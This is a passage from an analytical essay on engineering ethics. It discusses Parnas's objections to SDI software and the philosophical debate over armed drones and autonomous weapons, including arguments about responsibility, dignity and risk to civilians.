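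Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, wrote that his conclusions were "not based on political or policy judgments". He had consulted on defence projects for years and did not object to weapons development in general. His argument starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a bridge, or an amplifier working within its normal range, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can test some points and rely on mathematics for those in between. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change can make it behave entirely differently. Programmers therefore make it reliable by trial and error, fixing the failures that appear in testing and use.

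SDI, he argued, would break that process in several places:

- Programmers have to build assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys into the software, and the enemy can change them on the day of battle.
- An attack would knock out some of the sensors, weapons and communication links, and nobody could predict which ones would be left.
- Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for.
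- Nobody could repair it during that war. Programmers had flown out by helicopter to fix software on Navy ships, but a missile attack might be over in half an hour.
- The computers would face absolute deadlines with a workload that nobody could work out in advance.
- The system would be larger than any before it, and different teams would keep changing its parts separately.

Parnas also considered whether a mathematical proof that a program is correct could replace testing, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Tools for proving software correct have improved enormously since he wrote in 1985. His other objection applies however good the tools are. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so if the specification is based on a wrong guess about the decoys, a provably correct program will shoot at the wrong objects.

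### The replies

Commander James Offutt, the official who received the letter, granted that existing programming techniques would probably not be reliable enough. But he told Mohr that SDI was a research programme and that the panel's job was to look for new methods. He expected computer simulation to provide realistic tests. Others quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* thought Parnas had judged a half-formed concept too hastily. In notes headed *Computing for SDI* (1985), the computer scientist John McCarthy objected that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. These replies are fair objections to the word "never", because it is much easier to show that known methods fail than that all future ones will.

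Martin Moore replied from experience in Neumann's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), an email digest. He had written most of the central software for the system at Cape Canaveral that destroys rockets which veer towards populated areas. Nobody could test the system fully without deliberately blowing up a rocket, yet people relied on it. His example shows that a full test is not always necessary. It is less helpful for SDI, because an enemy would try to deceive SDI's software.

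The rest of the panel answered in December, in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). They concluded that engineers could build the software with technology attainable within several years, provided that the designers changed the whole system to make the programming easier. They agreed with Parnas that the software would contain errors and that nobody could run a full-scale test short of a war. They also judged that the contractors' designs they had reviewed were unlikely to work, because they needed excessively sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately.

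The panel's solution was to make the parts of the system depend less on one another. It pointed out that the United States had never tested its whole missile force at once either. But if a missile hits its target in 16 out of 20 tests, planners can estimate how many missiles in a large group would hit theirs, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. Planners might be able to make the same inference from small tests of a defence built from loosely connected groups of satellites. In some cases the panel found that tight coordination, for example to stop two weapons firing at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 percent, so giving it up would be a relatively small loss. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank that supported SDI, also argued that decentralising the system would simplify its software.

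The central question is whether the parts would fail independently, and that is an engineering question. Parnas had written that software can cope with broken components only under certain conditions, one of which is that failures are unlikely and statistically independent. An enemy has good reason to make failures both likely and correlated. If one satellite's software misclassifies a new decoy as a warhead, every satellite running the same software may make the same mistake at the same moment. Loose coordination stops one satellite's failure from spreading to the others, but it doesn't prevent errors in the software they share. Engineers can use simulation to look for such errors, but only with decoys that somebody has thought of.

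Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, built a teaching module around a 1985 debate between Parnas and Charles Seitz, a panel member who stayed. Bowyer thinks Parnas's technical argument is essentially correct and that Seitz did not refute it. In his summary, which he admits is oversimplified, Parnas argued that nobody could test the system and Seitz replied that engineers could build it. This is a little unfair to the panel's written report, which does address testing, though its answer depends heavily on independence.

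In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, reached a conclusion closer to Parnas's view. It found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically when first used in a real war. SDI officials replied that the country had fielded the Minuteman missile and the Navy's AEGIS ship defence without complete system tests.

### What the two sides still disagreed about

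The agreed-facts test also reveals a second disagreement, about what the defence had to achieve. Parnas measured the software against Reagan's goal of making nuclear missiles obsolete. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he called eliminating the fear of nuclear weapons a laudable goal, but argued that an untrustworthy defence would not let the country give up deterrence. The Eastport Study Group did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and wanted a defence that would stop enough warheads to make a Soviet planner unsure of success.

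Suppose, using invented figures, that everyone had agreed the system would probably stop a third of the warheads and had a one-in-ten chance of failing completely. That would be a failure for Parnas's purpose, because no president could give up deterrence in reliance on such a system, but it might be good value for the panel's. Which purpose the country should pay for is a political question that better software engineering would not have answered.

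Parnas's judgement was still an engineering one. He took a goal that the president had announced and assessed whether the proposed means could reach it, as engineers routinely do. But his conclusion applies only to that goal, so someone who cites it against a more modest defence has to argue the point again. Bowyer's students meet this problem when they compare Reagan's plan, which faced tens of thousands of warheads, with later plans to stop a handful from a small hostile state. Most people think the smaller system may be possible, because its builders could give it a great deal of spare capacity.

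Parnas's reasons apply only partly to drones. An army can test a small drone against real targets on a range, and if it fails in battle, programmers can change the software within days. His points about testing and repair are therefore weaker for drones, but his point about an enemy who changes the targets, by painting trucks or setting out decoys, still applies. Debugging the software in battle also exposes any civilians nearby to its mistakes, a problem Parnas had no occasion to discuss.

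### Why a code could reach this case

Parnas derived a professional duty from his technical conclusion. Mohr quotes him as writing that it was "our duty, as scientists and engineers", to tell the president and the public that they had no technological magic to offer. According to Stanford University's *Obligations*, a teaching page on the case, he later gave three rules for a professional: take responsibility for your own actions, do not ignore moral or ethical standards, and make sure you are solving a real problem, not only pleasing your superiors.

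Several codes contain a duty much like the one he claimed. Bowyer points to the software engineering code that ACM and the IEEE Computer Society jointly adopted some years after the resignation. Under this code, engineers should promptly tell the client or employer if they think a project is likely to fail or prove too expensive, and should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and meets its specification. The version of the ACM code that Bowyer quotes also required members to give thorough evaluations of computer systems and their risks.

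An engineering ethics code applies to Parnas's objection because he was questioning whether the product would do what the client was paying for. He was competent to judge that, and the client needed to know his judgment. Applying the code doesn't require a view on nuclear deterrence. Seitz had the same duty, and he met it by stating his honest belief that engineers could build the system. The code can require both men to be candid, but it can't be used to decide which of them is right about the software.

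It also does not say that a member who has reported the problem must resign. Parnas himself did not keep entirely to technical questions. Some people had told him that they knew the software was impossible but wanted the money to continue because it might fund good research. He asked whether that was honest, but wrote that he was "not an expert on moral or political issues" and offered no answer. A page later he answered the question by concluding that there was no justification for keeping up the pretence. This moral question is easy enough for a code to cover, because most engineers would agree that you should not let a client go on paying for something you believe cannot work.

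Bowyer notes that Parnas went further in the debate and argued that the United States should not pursue SDI at all. That conclusion needs premises about cost, deterrence and Soviet behaviour as well as software. A political motive for the technical argument would not invalidate the reasons Parnas gave, and the colleagues who disagreed with him had conceded several of them. A sceptic might suspect such a motive because, according to his CV, Parnas later became president of a group called Science for Peace.

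### "Safe" and "reliable enough"

Some phrases combine a factual estimate with a value judgement, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Moore wrote that the risk of his range-safety system failing was, in his opinion, "acceptably low". He was as well placed as anyone to estimate whether the risk was low, but calling it acceptable was a value judgement about the people living near the launch site, who might have had their own views.

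The Office of Technology Assessment had the same difficulty with "catastrophic failure". To make the term usable, it defined such a failure as a fall of 90 percent or more in the system's performance, and called the definition arbitrary. Engineers can estimate the chance of a 90 percent fall, but no experiment can tell them whether an 80 percent fall is also a catastrophe.

When someone on a board says that a drone is safe, it helps to ask separately how often it fails and under what conditions, what failure rate the speaker would accept, and who would be hurt. Engineers can answer the first question and much of the third. The second is a value judgement, even when it is written as a number in a specification.

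Technical standards also depend on value judgments. An engineer who certifies that a fuze meets a standard is answering an engineering question, but the committee that wrote the standard had to decide how many accidental explosions to tolerate.

### Two ways to sort a dispute wrongly

One mistake is to present a moral objection as a reliability problem. This is tempting because a board can dismiss an engineer's conscience more easily than a failed test, but the objection no longer applies once the fault is fixed. Suppose a board member believes that no machine should ever select a person to kill, but argues instead that the drone's error rate is too high. If the company cuts the error rate to a quarter of what it was, she should approve the drone by her stated argument. If she then raises a new objection, her colleagues will reasonably doubt the first one.

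A simple check is to ask the objector what test result would make her withdraw her objection. Someone who says, as Anthropic does, that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons should be able to describe the evidence that would change her mind. If no result would, the objection is moral, and she should say so. Many people hold both kinds of objection, which is fine as long as they keep them separate. The Los Angeles Times reported that the physicist Hans Bethe opposed SDI because he thought it would not work and because it might fuel the arms race. A better computer program would have addressed only the first objection.

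The opposite mistake is to excuse a technical failure as a policy choice. In 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, indicated that the country would probably deploy some missile defences before it had finished testing them. He argued that even a defence that did not work properly would make an adversary think twice. Bowyer takes this as an example of how the technical and political questions differ, which is right to the extent that a government may decide a doubtful defence is worth buying. But if a successful test shows that the system works, and a failed one does not matter because the system deters anyway, the tests no longer inform the decision. The claim that the system deters is also a factual one, about what a foreign government will believe, and it needs its own evidence.

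The excuse does more harm when the people making the policy do not know about the failure. Nira Schwartz, a whistleblower in a case that Bowyer recounts, alleged that the defence contractor TRW knew its software was far worse at telling warheads from decoys than it had reported to the government. A Pentagon criminal investigator supported her in very strong terms. A review team found the programs well designed and said they worked properly, provided that the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use. About sixteen years earlier, Parnas had made the same point in his first objection. Officials who are told about this condition can still decide to buy the system, but a contractor that reports only that the software works has made part of that decision for them.

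## The moral arguments about drones and autonomous weapons, and what they rest on

Parnas's objection to missile defence was mostly about what its software could do. In May 2015 Les Chambers raised a more direct objection to autonomous weapons, on a system safety mailing list hosted by Bielefeld University in Germany. He had just heard the AI researcher Stuart Russell describe on the radio an Israeli weapon that circles near the enemy, locks onto a radar signal and destroys the radar with no further human involvement. Chambers wrote that it would do so even if the radar were in a preschool. He called autonomous weapons "the antithesis of functional safety", the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must not fail dangerously. He thought that engineers should not help to develop them, and that a code of ethics should prohibit such work.

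Peter Ladkin, a professor at the university, replied within hours. In *Drones* (2015), he gave what he called the standard response, in eight steps. Some are factual and others are about values.

| Ladkin's step | Kind of claim | Could better engineering change it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. States X and Y are at war | Supposition | No |
| 2. X has a duty to defend its citizens | Value | No |
| 3. X may need to take aggressive action that puts some of its own people at risk | Factual | In part, by putting machines at risk instead |
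| 4. X may take such action while minimising the risk to its own soldiers | Value | No |
| 5. Killing particular agents of Y can help X defend its citizens | Factual, though whether X may assassinate people is a value question | Hardly |
| 6. Destroying Y's weapons or munitions can help too | Factual | Hardly |
| 7. Drones can do both jobs with less risk to X's soldiers than sending people | Factual | Yes |
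| 8. X may act only if it minimises the risk to non-combatants | Value | No, but engineering affects how well X can comply |

Ladkin thought the drones of 2015 did well on step 4 and badly on step 8. A rifle shot kills one person, and a grenade has a destructive radius of 2 or 3 metres. He put the radius for a Hellfire missile, the usual weapon of American drones, at ten times that of a grenade, so it covers about a hundred times the area. Engineers can measure the destructive radius, and a smaller warhead would reduce it. The comparison also depends on the alternative. Ladkin compared drones with soldiers on foot, but if X would otherwise send a jet with a large bomb, the drone may be less dangerous to bystanders.

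Ladkin had another complaint, which a smaller warhead would not address. Drawing on *Drone Theory*, by the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, he wrote that drone operators often killed people they could not identify, on the basis of a general pattern of behaviour, in a country with which the United States was not at war. A more accurate missile is more likely to hit the chosen person, but that may be the wrong person.

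Ladkin also noticed that a state can appear to meet step 8 by widening its definition of a combatant. If every man near a suspect counts as a fighter, the official number of civilian deaths falls even though the same people die. A low reported rate of civilian deaths is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who counted the deaths and how they defined a combatant.

He concluded that it "doesn't obviously follow" that developing armed drones is morally wrong, any more than it does for tanks, and said he had largely kept his own views out of the argument. The argument answers Chambers's complaint that these weapons kill people instead of protecting them, because by step 2 a weapon may do both. But Chambers was writing about weapons that choose their own targets, and none of the eight steps covers who chooses the target, so the objections to autonomy itself need separate arguments.

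### The duty to spare one's own soldiers

Ladkin's step 4 permits a state to protect its soldiers. The philosopher Bradley Strawser had argued in 2010 that it must, and that this can make drones obligatory. Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. If we have a morally justified goal, we must minimise the risk to our soldiers in pursuing it, unless doing so would sacrifice some greater value.
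2. Using a drone instead of conventional forces usually reduces the risk to our soldiers.
3. Using a drone usually does not sacrifice any greater value.
4. So using drones is sometimes obligatory.

The principle is easy to accept in other settings. For example, a police department with a bomb-disposal robot would be wrong to send an officer to defuse a bomb by hand. But Strawser's argument applies only if the operation is justified. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) observes that a duty to move soldiers out of danger is less compelling if their orders are to achieve something unjust. An official therefore can't use the argument to avoid asking whether the operation is right.

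Whether drones reduce risk is a factual question, and there is little doubt that they reduce the risk to soldiers' lives. Some critics worry about the psychological strain on drone crews and about how much the work resembles a video game. Jenkins replies that people in danger of being killed are under more stress than people in an air-conditioned building, and that a safe crew has more time to check its information.

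Most of the dispute is about whether drones sacrifice something more important than what they gain. The obvious example is civilian safety, but Jenkins thinks it is far from settled that drones cause more harm to civilians than conventional strikes do. Another worry is that operators come to see their enemies as pieces in a game. Jenkins doubts this is new, since cruise missiles must have had the same effect long ago.

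Others object that it is unfair or disrespectful to kill people who have no chance of hitting back. Ladkin's message gives the best reason to take this objection seriously. One traditional excuse for killing in battle is that soldiers are in danger, often not by choice, and are generally entitled to defend themselves. A drone pilot thousands of miles away can't use that excuse. The pilot can still claim to be defending other people, and an artillery crew far behind the front would largely have to rely on the same claim. Strawser regards drones as the latest stage in a long history of moving soldiers further from their enemies. Galliott's *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection* is a direct response to Strawser. According to Hall's summary, Galliott holds that drone warfare violates proportionality, properly understood. Proportionality is the rule that the harm done must not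 be excessive in relation to what an attack, or a war, achieves.

Strawser's argument supports drones much better than it supports autonomous weapons. A Reaper's crew is already out of danger, so letting the aircraft choose its own targets does not make them safer. The argument would apply to autonomous weapons only where remote control is impossible, for example because of jamming, and the army would otherwise have to send people. Engineers and officers can find out whether a particular case meets those conditions.

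### Machines that might obey the law better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has a different reason for building autonomous weapons, which is that they might spare civilians. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, starts from the assumption that people will go on fighting wars. His case can be put in four steps:

1. Soldiers break the laws of war often enough to kill many civilians.
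2. Autonomous weapons could eventually break them less often.
3. Such weapons do not need to be perfect, only better than the soldiers they replace.
4. So we should develop them, and may use them once they are better.

Some evidence supports the first step. The entry *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. In a newspaper article, Arkin called the slaughter of civilians "utterly unacceptable" and wrote that robotics must help reduce it.

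In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) lists Arkin's reasons for the second step. A robot does not feel fear or anger, can combine information from many sources quickly, and may have better sensors than a person. It can take more risks to confirm a target, since losing a robot matters less than losing a soldier. For example, a robot at a checkpoint could wait for a closer look at a car that does not stop, when a frightened young soldier might shoot.

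Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) replied that telling a fearful civilian from a threatening fighter requires an understanding of intentions, "something a robot could not do". Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, supplied further examples:

- In parts of the world, men who are not fighters carry guns as a matter of honour.
- A tank may be standing in a playground for children to climb on.
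- A soldier lying still may be waiting in ambush or may be unconscious, in which case the law forbids attacking him.
- The number of civilian deaths that the law allows in an attack depends on what the attack is meant to achieve and what other means are available.

In 2016 Sparrow thought that a computer would need something like human-level general intelligence to make many of these judgements. A reply to him, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argued that machines can outperform people whether or not they understand what they are doing, and cited AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player. AI has since become far better at interpreting scenes and predicting what people will do, so the claim that machines could not make these judgements is a poor basis for a permanent objection. But Go is played with every piece in view, whereas an enemy soldier may dress as a farmer because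 he knows which signs the software uses to identify soldiers.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, still thinks judgement is the obstacle and more data will not remove it. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gunners confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

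Ramos concludes that people must keep the decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. The story only partly supports this. It clearly shows what it means for someone to take responsibility, but the person who made the mistake was an experienced leader with good information, which is roughly what Arkin would expect. Ramos grants that software flagging contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome.

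Ramos and Sparrow partly agree about where autonomous weapons could work. Ramos thinks they may be suitable at high altitude or on the open ocean. Sparrow thinks submarines, aircraft and tanks in a defined area are much easier to identify as military targets than insurgents in a city, and that machines might even do this better than people. He still worries about surrender. A warship too badly damaged to fight is no longer a legitimate target, but it may look the same on radar as one that can still fight.

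Even if all this were solved, the third step of Arkin's case would still be in dispute, because it is about values. Sparrow asks us to imagine a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters. The soldier can't defend this by saying that other soldiers usually kill three. We expect soldiers to meet the standard fully, even though they often fail, and Sparrow thinks that someone who sends out a machine expecting it to fail can be excused only if the number of deaths is all that matters. Arkin could answer that the lower number matters a great deal to the third civilian, who would otherwise have died.

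Civilians' preferences do not settle the matter either. Some writers report that people in the tribal areas of Pakistan preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were much more destructive. Sparrow replies that making people choose between two ways for uninvited soldiers to put their lives at risk is a kind of coercion, so agreeing to the safer one is not real consent. That seems right, but their preference is still evidence about which option is less bad for them, and an official who has already decided to attack should not ignore it.

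### The responsibility gap

An older argument of Sparrow's does not depend on how often machines make mistakes. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine worked out that guarding prisoners would be too costly, or wanted to frighten the soldiers watching. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom we should try, and argues as follows:

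1. It is ethical to use a weapon in war only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army about the machine's limits, or if it has learned to act in ways that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible for a choice that the machine really made for itself.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
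5. So it is unethical to use such weapons.

The first premise comes from the idea that the least we owe our enemies is that someone answers for killing them. Sparrow thinks their families are also entitled to know who was responsible and why. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to be fully to blame.

More intelligent machines would not obviously help. If a machine could suffer in a way that made punishment meaningful, its death would also matter, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone. Making machines more predictable would help a good deal, because the second and third premises depend on the makers and the commander being unable to foresee or control what the weapon does.

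Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the comparison the argument relies on. They write that nobody doubts that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in Uganda and neighbouring countries. Someone who lets a learner drive off alone is responsible for the resulting crash *because* the learner was not fully competent. By the same reasoning, a commander who sends out a machine that is not fit to make choices about killing is responsible for what it does.

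IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes two similar ideas in law. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a woman who mixes poison with sugar and has her ten-year-old son give it to her husband is the murderer. Command responsibility makes commanders answerable for crimes by the forces under them, generally when they knew or should have known and did not act. Neither quite fits Sparrow's example. Unlike the woman, the commander did not intend the killing, in this case the bombing of prisoners. If nobody could have foreseen that the aircraft would do this, it is also hard to say that the commander should have known. After it has happened once, though, anyone who sends out the same model again has been warned.

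Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, and propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept a "blank check" for whatever the machine does. The victims' families would then at least have a named person to hold responsible. Volunteering makes punishment less unfair to that person, but the volunteer still didn't decide to kill the prisoners, and we would not usually let someone serve another person's sentence because they had offered to.

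Some philosophers reject the gap altogether. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Sparrow has also narrowed his claim. In 2007 he already accepted that whoever fired the weapons of the time was responsible for them, as with artillery that sometimes misses. By 2016 he suspected his argument needed a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons would have.

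The strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 supports that suspicion. In an interview about it in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow was not sure that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen what it would attack and where. If people did make those choices, they are responsible for the deaths in the ordinary way. Finding them and bringing them to court is very difficult, as it is after most wartime killings.

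### Sharing out the risk

Simpson and Müller also attack Sparrow's first premise, pointing out that engineered products sometimes kill people without anyone being to blame. Suppose a town builds a sound bridge, and a once-in-300-years flood washes it away. The town could have built a stronger bridge, but it had better uses for the money. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for the reliability that a product *ought* to have. If the product meets that level and still fails, someone may owe compensation, but nobody deserves blame.

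A weapon differs from a bridge because the people it endangers get no benefit from it. Simpson and Müller accept that saving lives overall is not enough to justify putting particular people at risk. They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman and add the last policy below. In the example, twenty million people each face some risk of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
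|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than policy E, but does so by making one million people five times less safe than before. Under policy G, some people gain more than others and nobody loses. Simpson and Müller argue that a good enough autonomous weapon would be like G, because the army's own soldiers would face no risk and enemy civilians would face less risk than they would from human soldiers.

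This gives two conditions for using such a weapon. The weapon must put enemy civilians at less risk than an army of people would, and the risk must be as low as is technically feasible. A robot that attacked one non-combatant for every hundred combatants might pass, if soldiers did worse and nobody could build a better robot. Simpson and Müller do not rely on adding up lives, as Arkin does, because each civilian is better off. They call it a "deep and difficult question" whether autonomous weapons will reduce the risk, and engineers can help to answer it for most weapons.

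Simpson and Müller hold that an engineer who builds a weapon below its tolerance level is to blame for the unjust deaths that result, as are officials who fail to regulate it. But somebody has to set that level. A medicines regulator answers, at least indirectly, to the patients who may suffer side effects, whereas a defence ministry that decides how many foreign civilians its robots may kill by mistake does not answer to those civilians and has every reason to set a lenient level. Simpson and Müller want national and international regulation, which would reduce this problem only if the regulators were more independent than the army.

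### The dignity objection

Many people would still object to an autonomous weapon that never hit a civilian. Two of the best-known versions of this objection come from Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, and Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations. Asaro argues that because people have a right to life, a human being must judge in each case whether killing is legitimate, and may not delegate that judgement to a machine. Heyns argues that a machine treats the person it targets as an object to destroy, and leaves that person with no one whose humanity he could appeal to. Put together, the argument runs:

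1. It is wrong to kill a person, even an enemy soldier, unless someone has considered that person as a human being and judged the killing to be justified.
2. A machine cannot do this.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, no human being does it either.
4. So killing people with autonomous weapons is wrong, however accurate they are.

In a 2016 article, Sparrow tries to base this on the work of the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war, whatever we do intentionally to another person must be aimed at him "as a subject". That principle allows shooting at an enemy because he is shooting at you, but on this view it rules out a process in which, as Sparrow puts it, nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

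The obvious reply is that firing a shell shows no more respect for the people it kills than using an autonomous weapon does. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a point 1,000 km away does not know who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. *Robots and Respect* (2016), the reply to Sparrow, calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". It adds that if sending soldiers would be permissible and sending machines would kill fewer civilians, sending the machines is consistent with respect as most people understand it.

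Defenders of the dignity objection could accept the comparison and also condemn mines and some long-range bombardment. Many people are uneasy about those weapons, and most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. But this turns a narrow objection to a new weapon into a very broad objection to how armies fight. Defenders could also say that the officer with the cruise missile at least chose the building and could have asked who was inside. That is a real difference from a drone that searches a district for anyone who fits a description. The difference is smaller for a drone that an operator sends to one particular building, and there is none for a mine.

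Sparrow accepts much of the reply. If the robot is only a tool, he writes, then the officer who launches it does the killing, and that officer can have a relationship with the victims. But he argues that this relationship is disrespectful because of what people take killing with a robot to express. Mutilating a corpse hurts nobody, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it shows. It is wrong even though what counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and takes it as evidence that most people think doing so treats human beings like vermin.

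He admits that this makes the case weaker than many critics would like, but he thinks it is enough to justify a treaty. Its weak point is the survey, because people may have been hostile only in the expectation that robots would malfunction, which is a different objection and one that engineers might remove. Customs also change, and people who see such weapons on the news every week may stop finding them shocking. Someone who believes that the killing is wrong in itself will not want the argument to depend on public reaction.

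In the 2026 interview, Sparrow was also relaxed about some machines that choose targets. He said it was "hard to get too worried" about modern anti-tank mines, which can tell an armoured vehicle from a tractor. Some wait to explode until they have counted the whole column into the minefield. He also mentioned the Israeli Harpy, which has long done what Chambers complained about, flying around until someone switches on an air-defence radar and then crashing into it. The dignity objection is strongest against machines that pick out people and harder to apply to those that pick out objects, though an attack on a tank can kill its crew, and a drone looking for a propane tank can kill people nearby.

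### Wars that are easier to start

The objections so far concern what a weapon does once a war has begun. David Cortright, in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), was more worried about what happens before. He denied that he objected to drones for keeping soldiers safe. His concern was that their availability "may weaken necessary moral and political constraints against the use of force". The argument has these steps:

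1. Fear of losing their own soldiers restrains governments from using force.
2. Drones and autonomous weapons reduce those losses.
3. So governments that have them will use force more often.
4. Many of the additional uses will be unjust.
5. So there is a strong reason not to have these weapons, or to restrict them.

The second step is plainly true of some operations. The Reapers lost in the war with Iran had no pilots on board. It is hard to know whether this made the war more likely, since many things go into such a decision and nobody can rerun it without the drones. Sparrow thinks the effect is likely, and adds that militaries may take more aggressive risks with drones in peacetime because no pilot's life is in danger. The claim is plausible, but the argument for how drones could have this effect is stronger than the evidence for how large it is.

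Jenkins questions whether additional uses of force would be bad. If drones had made it politically easier to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, we should be glad of them. He concludes that people have to judge each case separately and that drone strikes are not the problem in themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks drones are always wrong. It is less helpful to a legislator deciding whether to buy a thousand of them, who has to consider all the likely uses, good and bad, by this government and its successors.

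The argument also weakens Simpson and Müller's position. Their policy G compares the risk to enemy civilians from robots with the risk from human soldiers in the same war. If the war would not have happened without the robots, civilians would have faced almost no risk from human soldiers, so even a very accurate robot makes them worse off. Arkin's comparison has the same weakness. Both comparisons are sound for a war that would happen anyway, such as a country's defense against an invasion.

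Better engineering strengthens this objection. The safer a weapon makes war for the side that owns it, the less there is to restrain that side. Even improvements in accuracy may weaken restraint, if they persuade voters that a strike will harm only the guilty. Luke Moffett, a law professor in Belfast, discusses a related problem in *The Human Cost of AI in War* (Moffett, 2026), a podcast about why precision is not enough to limit civilian casualties. If each strike kills half as many civilians but there are three times as many strikes, more civilians die.

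### What would remain if the weapons worked

If an army ten years from now had an autonomous weapon that made a tenth as many mistakes as soldiers do, and everyone accepted the figures, some objections to autonomous weapons would hold up better than others.

| Objection | What better engineering could do | What people could still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes kill too many bystanders | Reduce the deaths, for example with smaller warheads | Whether the person targeted was a legitimate target |
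| Machines cannot tell fighters from civilians | Reduce the errors, probably first at sea and in the air | Whether doing better than soldiers is good enough |
| Nobody is responsible for what the machine does | Make the machine more predictable | Whether every wrongful death needs someone to blame |
| It is degrading to be killed by a machine | Very little | The whole objection |
| Low-risk weapons make war easier to start | Make the problem worse | How governments will behave, and which wars are just |

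Step 2 of the main argument, that people who agree on the facts can still disagree about a weapon, depends on the right-hand column. The dispute about dignity is a much better basis for it than today's error rates. Sparrow and his critics could accept the same casualty figures for every weapon and still disagree about whether sending a machine to kill someone shows contempt. Step 2 requires only that test results cannot show which side is right, so it does not depend on Sparrow being right.

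Agreeing on the facts would only partly settle the argument that drones make wars easier to start. The objection would fail if historians showed that drones make no difference to how readily governments go to war. But if drones were shown to lead to more wars, people would still have to decide whether preventing or winning wars with drones was worth it.

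## Where design decisions settle moral questions

Disputes about dignity, or about whether a weapon makes wars easier to start, concern the weapon as a whole, but designers face moral questions in individual technical decisions, often without noticing. For example, the software in a drone's seeker needs a rule for how closely a vehicle must match a military one before it counts as a target. If no official chooses that rule, a programmer will, perhaps by leaving a default value in place.

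The most serious objection to separating values from engineering is that design decisions can settle moral questions. A board can use the agreed-facts test to sort its questions and pass the value questions to a minister. But if the minister never answers them, the army still receives a weapon whose design settles them. The separation may even do harm, because engineers who think values are somebody else's job have little reason to look for value judgments in their own work.

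The objection is right about how people build weapons. A programmer who chooses the seeker's rule answers a factual question and a moral one at the same time, but it is usually possible to separate the two questions afterward.

### Low bridges and missing antennas

The best-known statement of the general idea is Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", which argued that technologies can have political qualities. Winner's main example was about 200 low overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, near New York. According to Winner, the master builder Robert Moses made them too low for buses to keep poor and black New Yorkers away. If so, Moses's prejudice continued to shape the city through the overpasses he built.

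The story is doubtful. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to two conversations in a 1974 biography of Moses, one with an engineer who had worked for him and the other with a planner who, decades later, bought a yardstick and measured a bridge at eleven feet. American parkways were closed to buses and trucks, apparently with one exception, so Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to. People could also reach the beaches by other roads, and raising the bridges would have been very expensive.

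A designer's bad intention is easy to imagine but hard to prove, so it is safer for critics of weapons to show what a design does than to guess what its makers wanted. The ban on buses was enough to produce the effect Winner attributed to the bridges, so anyone judging a machine also has to look at the rules for using it.

Winner also made a weaker claim, that some technologies suit or require certain social arrangements, whatever their designers intended. The Molniya drones that struck Zaporizhzhia are a better example of this than the bridges. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, the drones had no antennas, so nobody could call one back after launch. Their builders may only have wanted to save money or make jamming useless, but a later order to supervise every attack could not have been carried out without new hardware. Low bridges are likewise harder to undo than a ban on buses, because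 somebody has to rebuild them.

### How designers decide who can be responsible

Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman apply a similar idea to responsibility in Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017). An artificial agent, in their sense, is a program or robot that acts with some independence from the people who deploy it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

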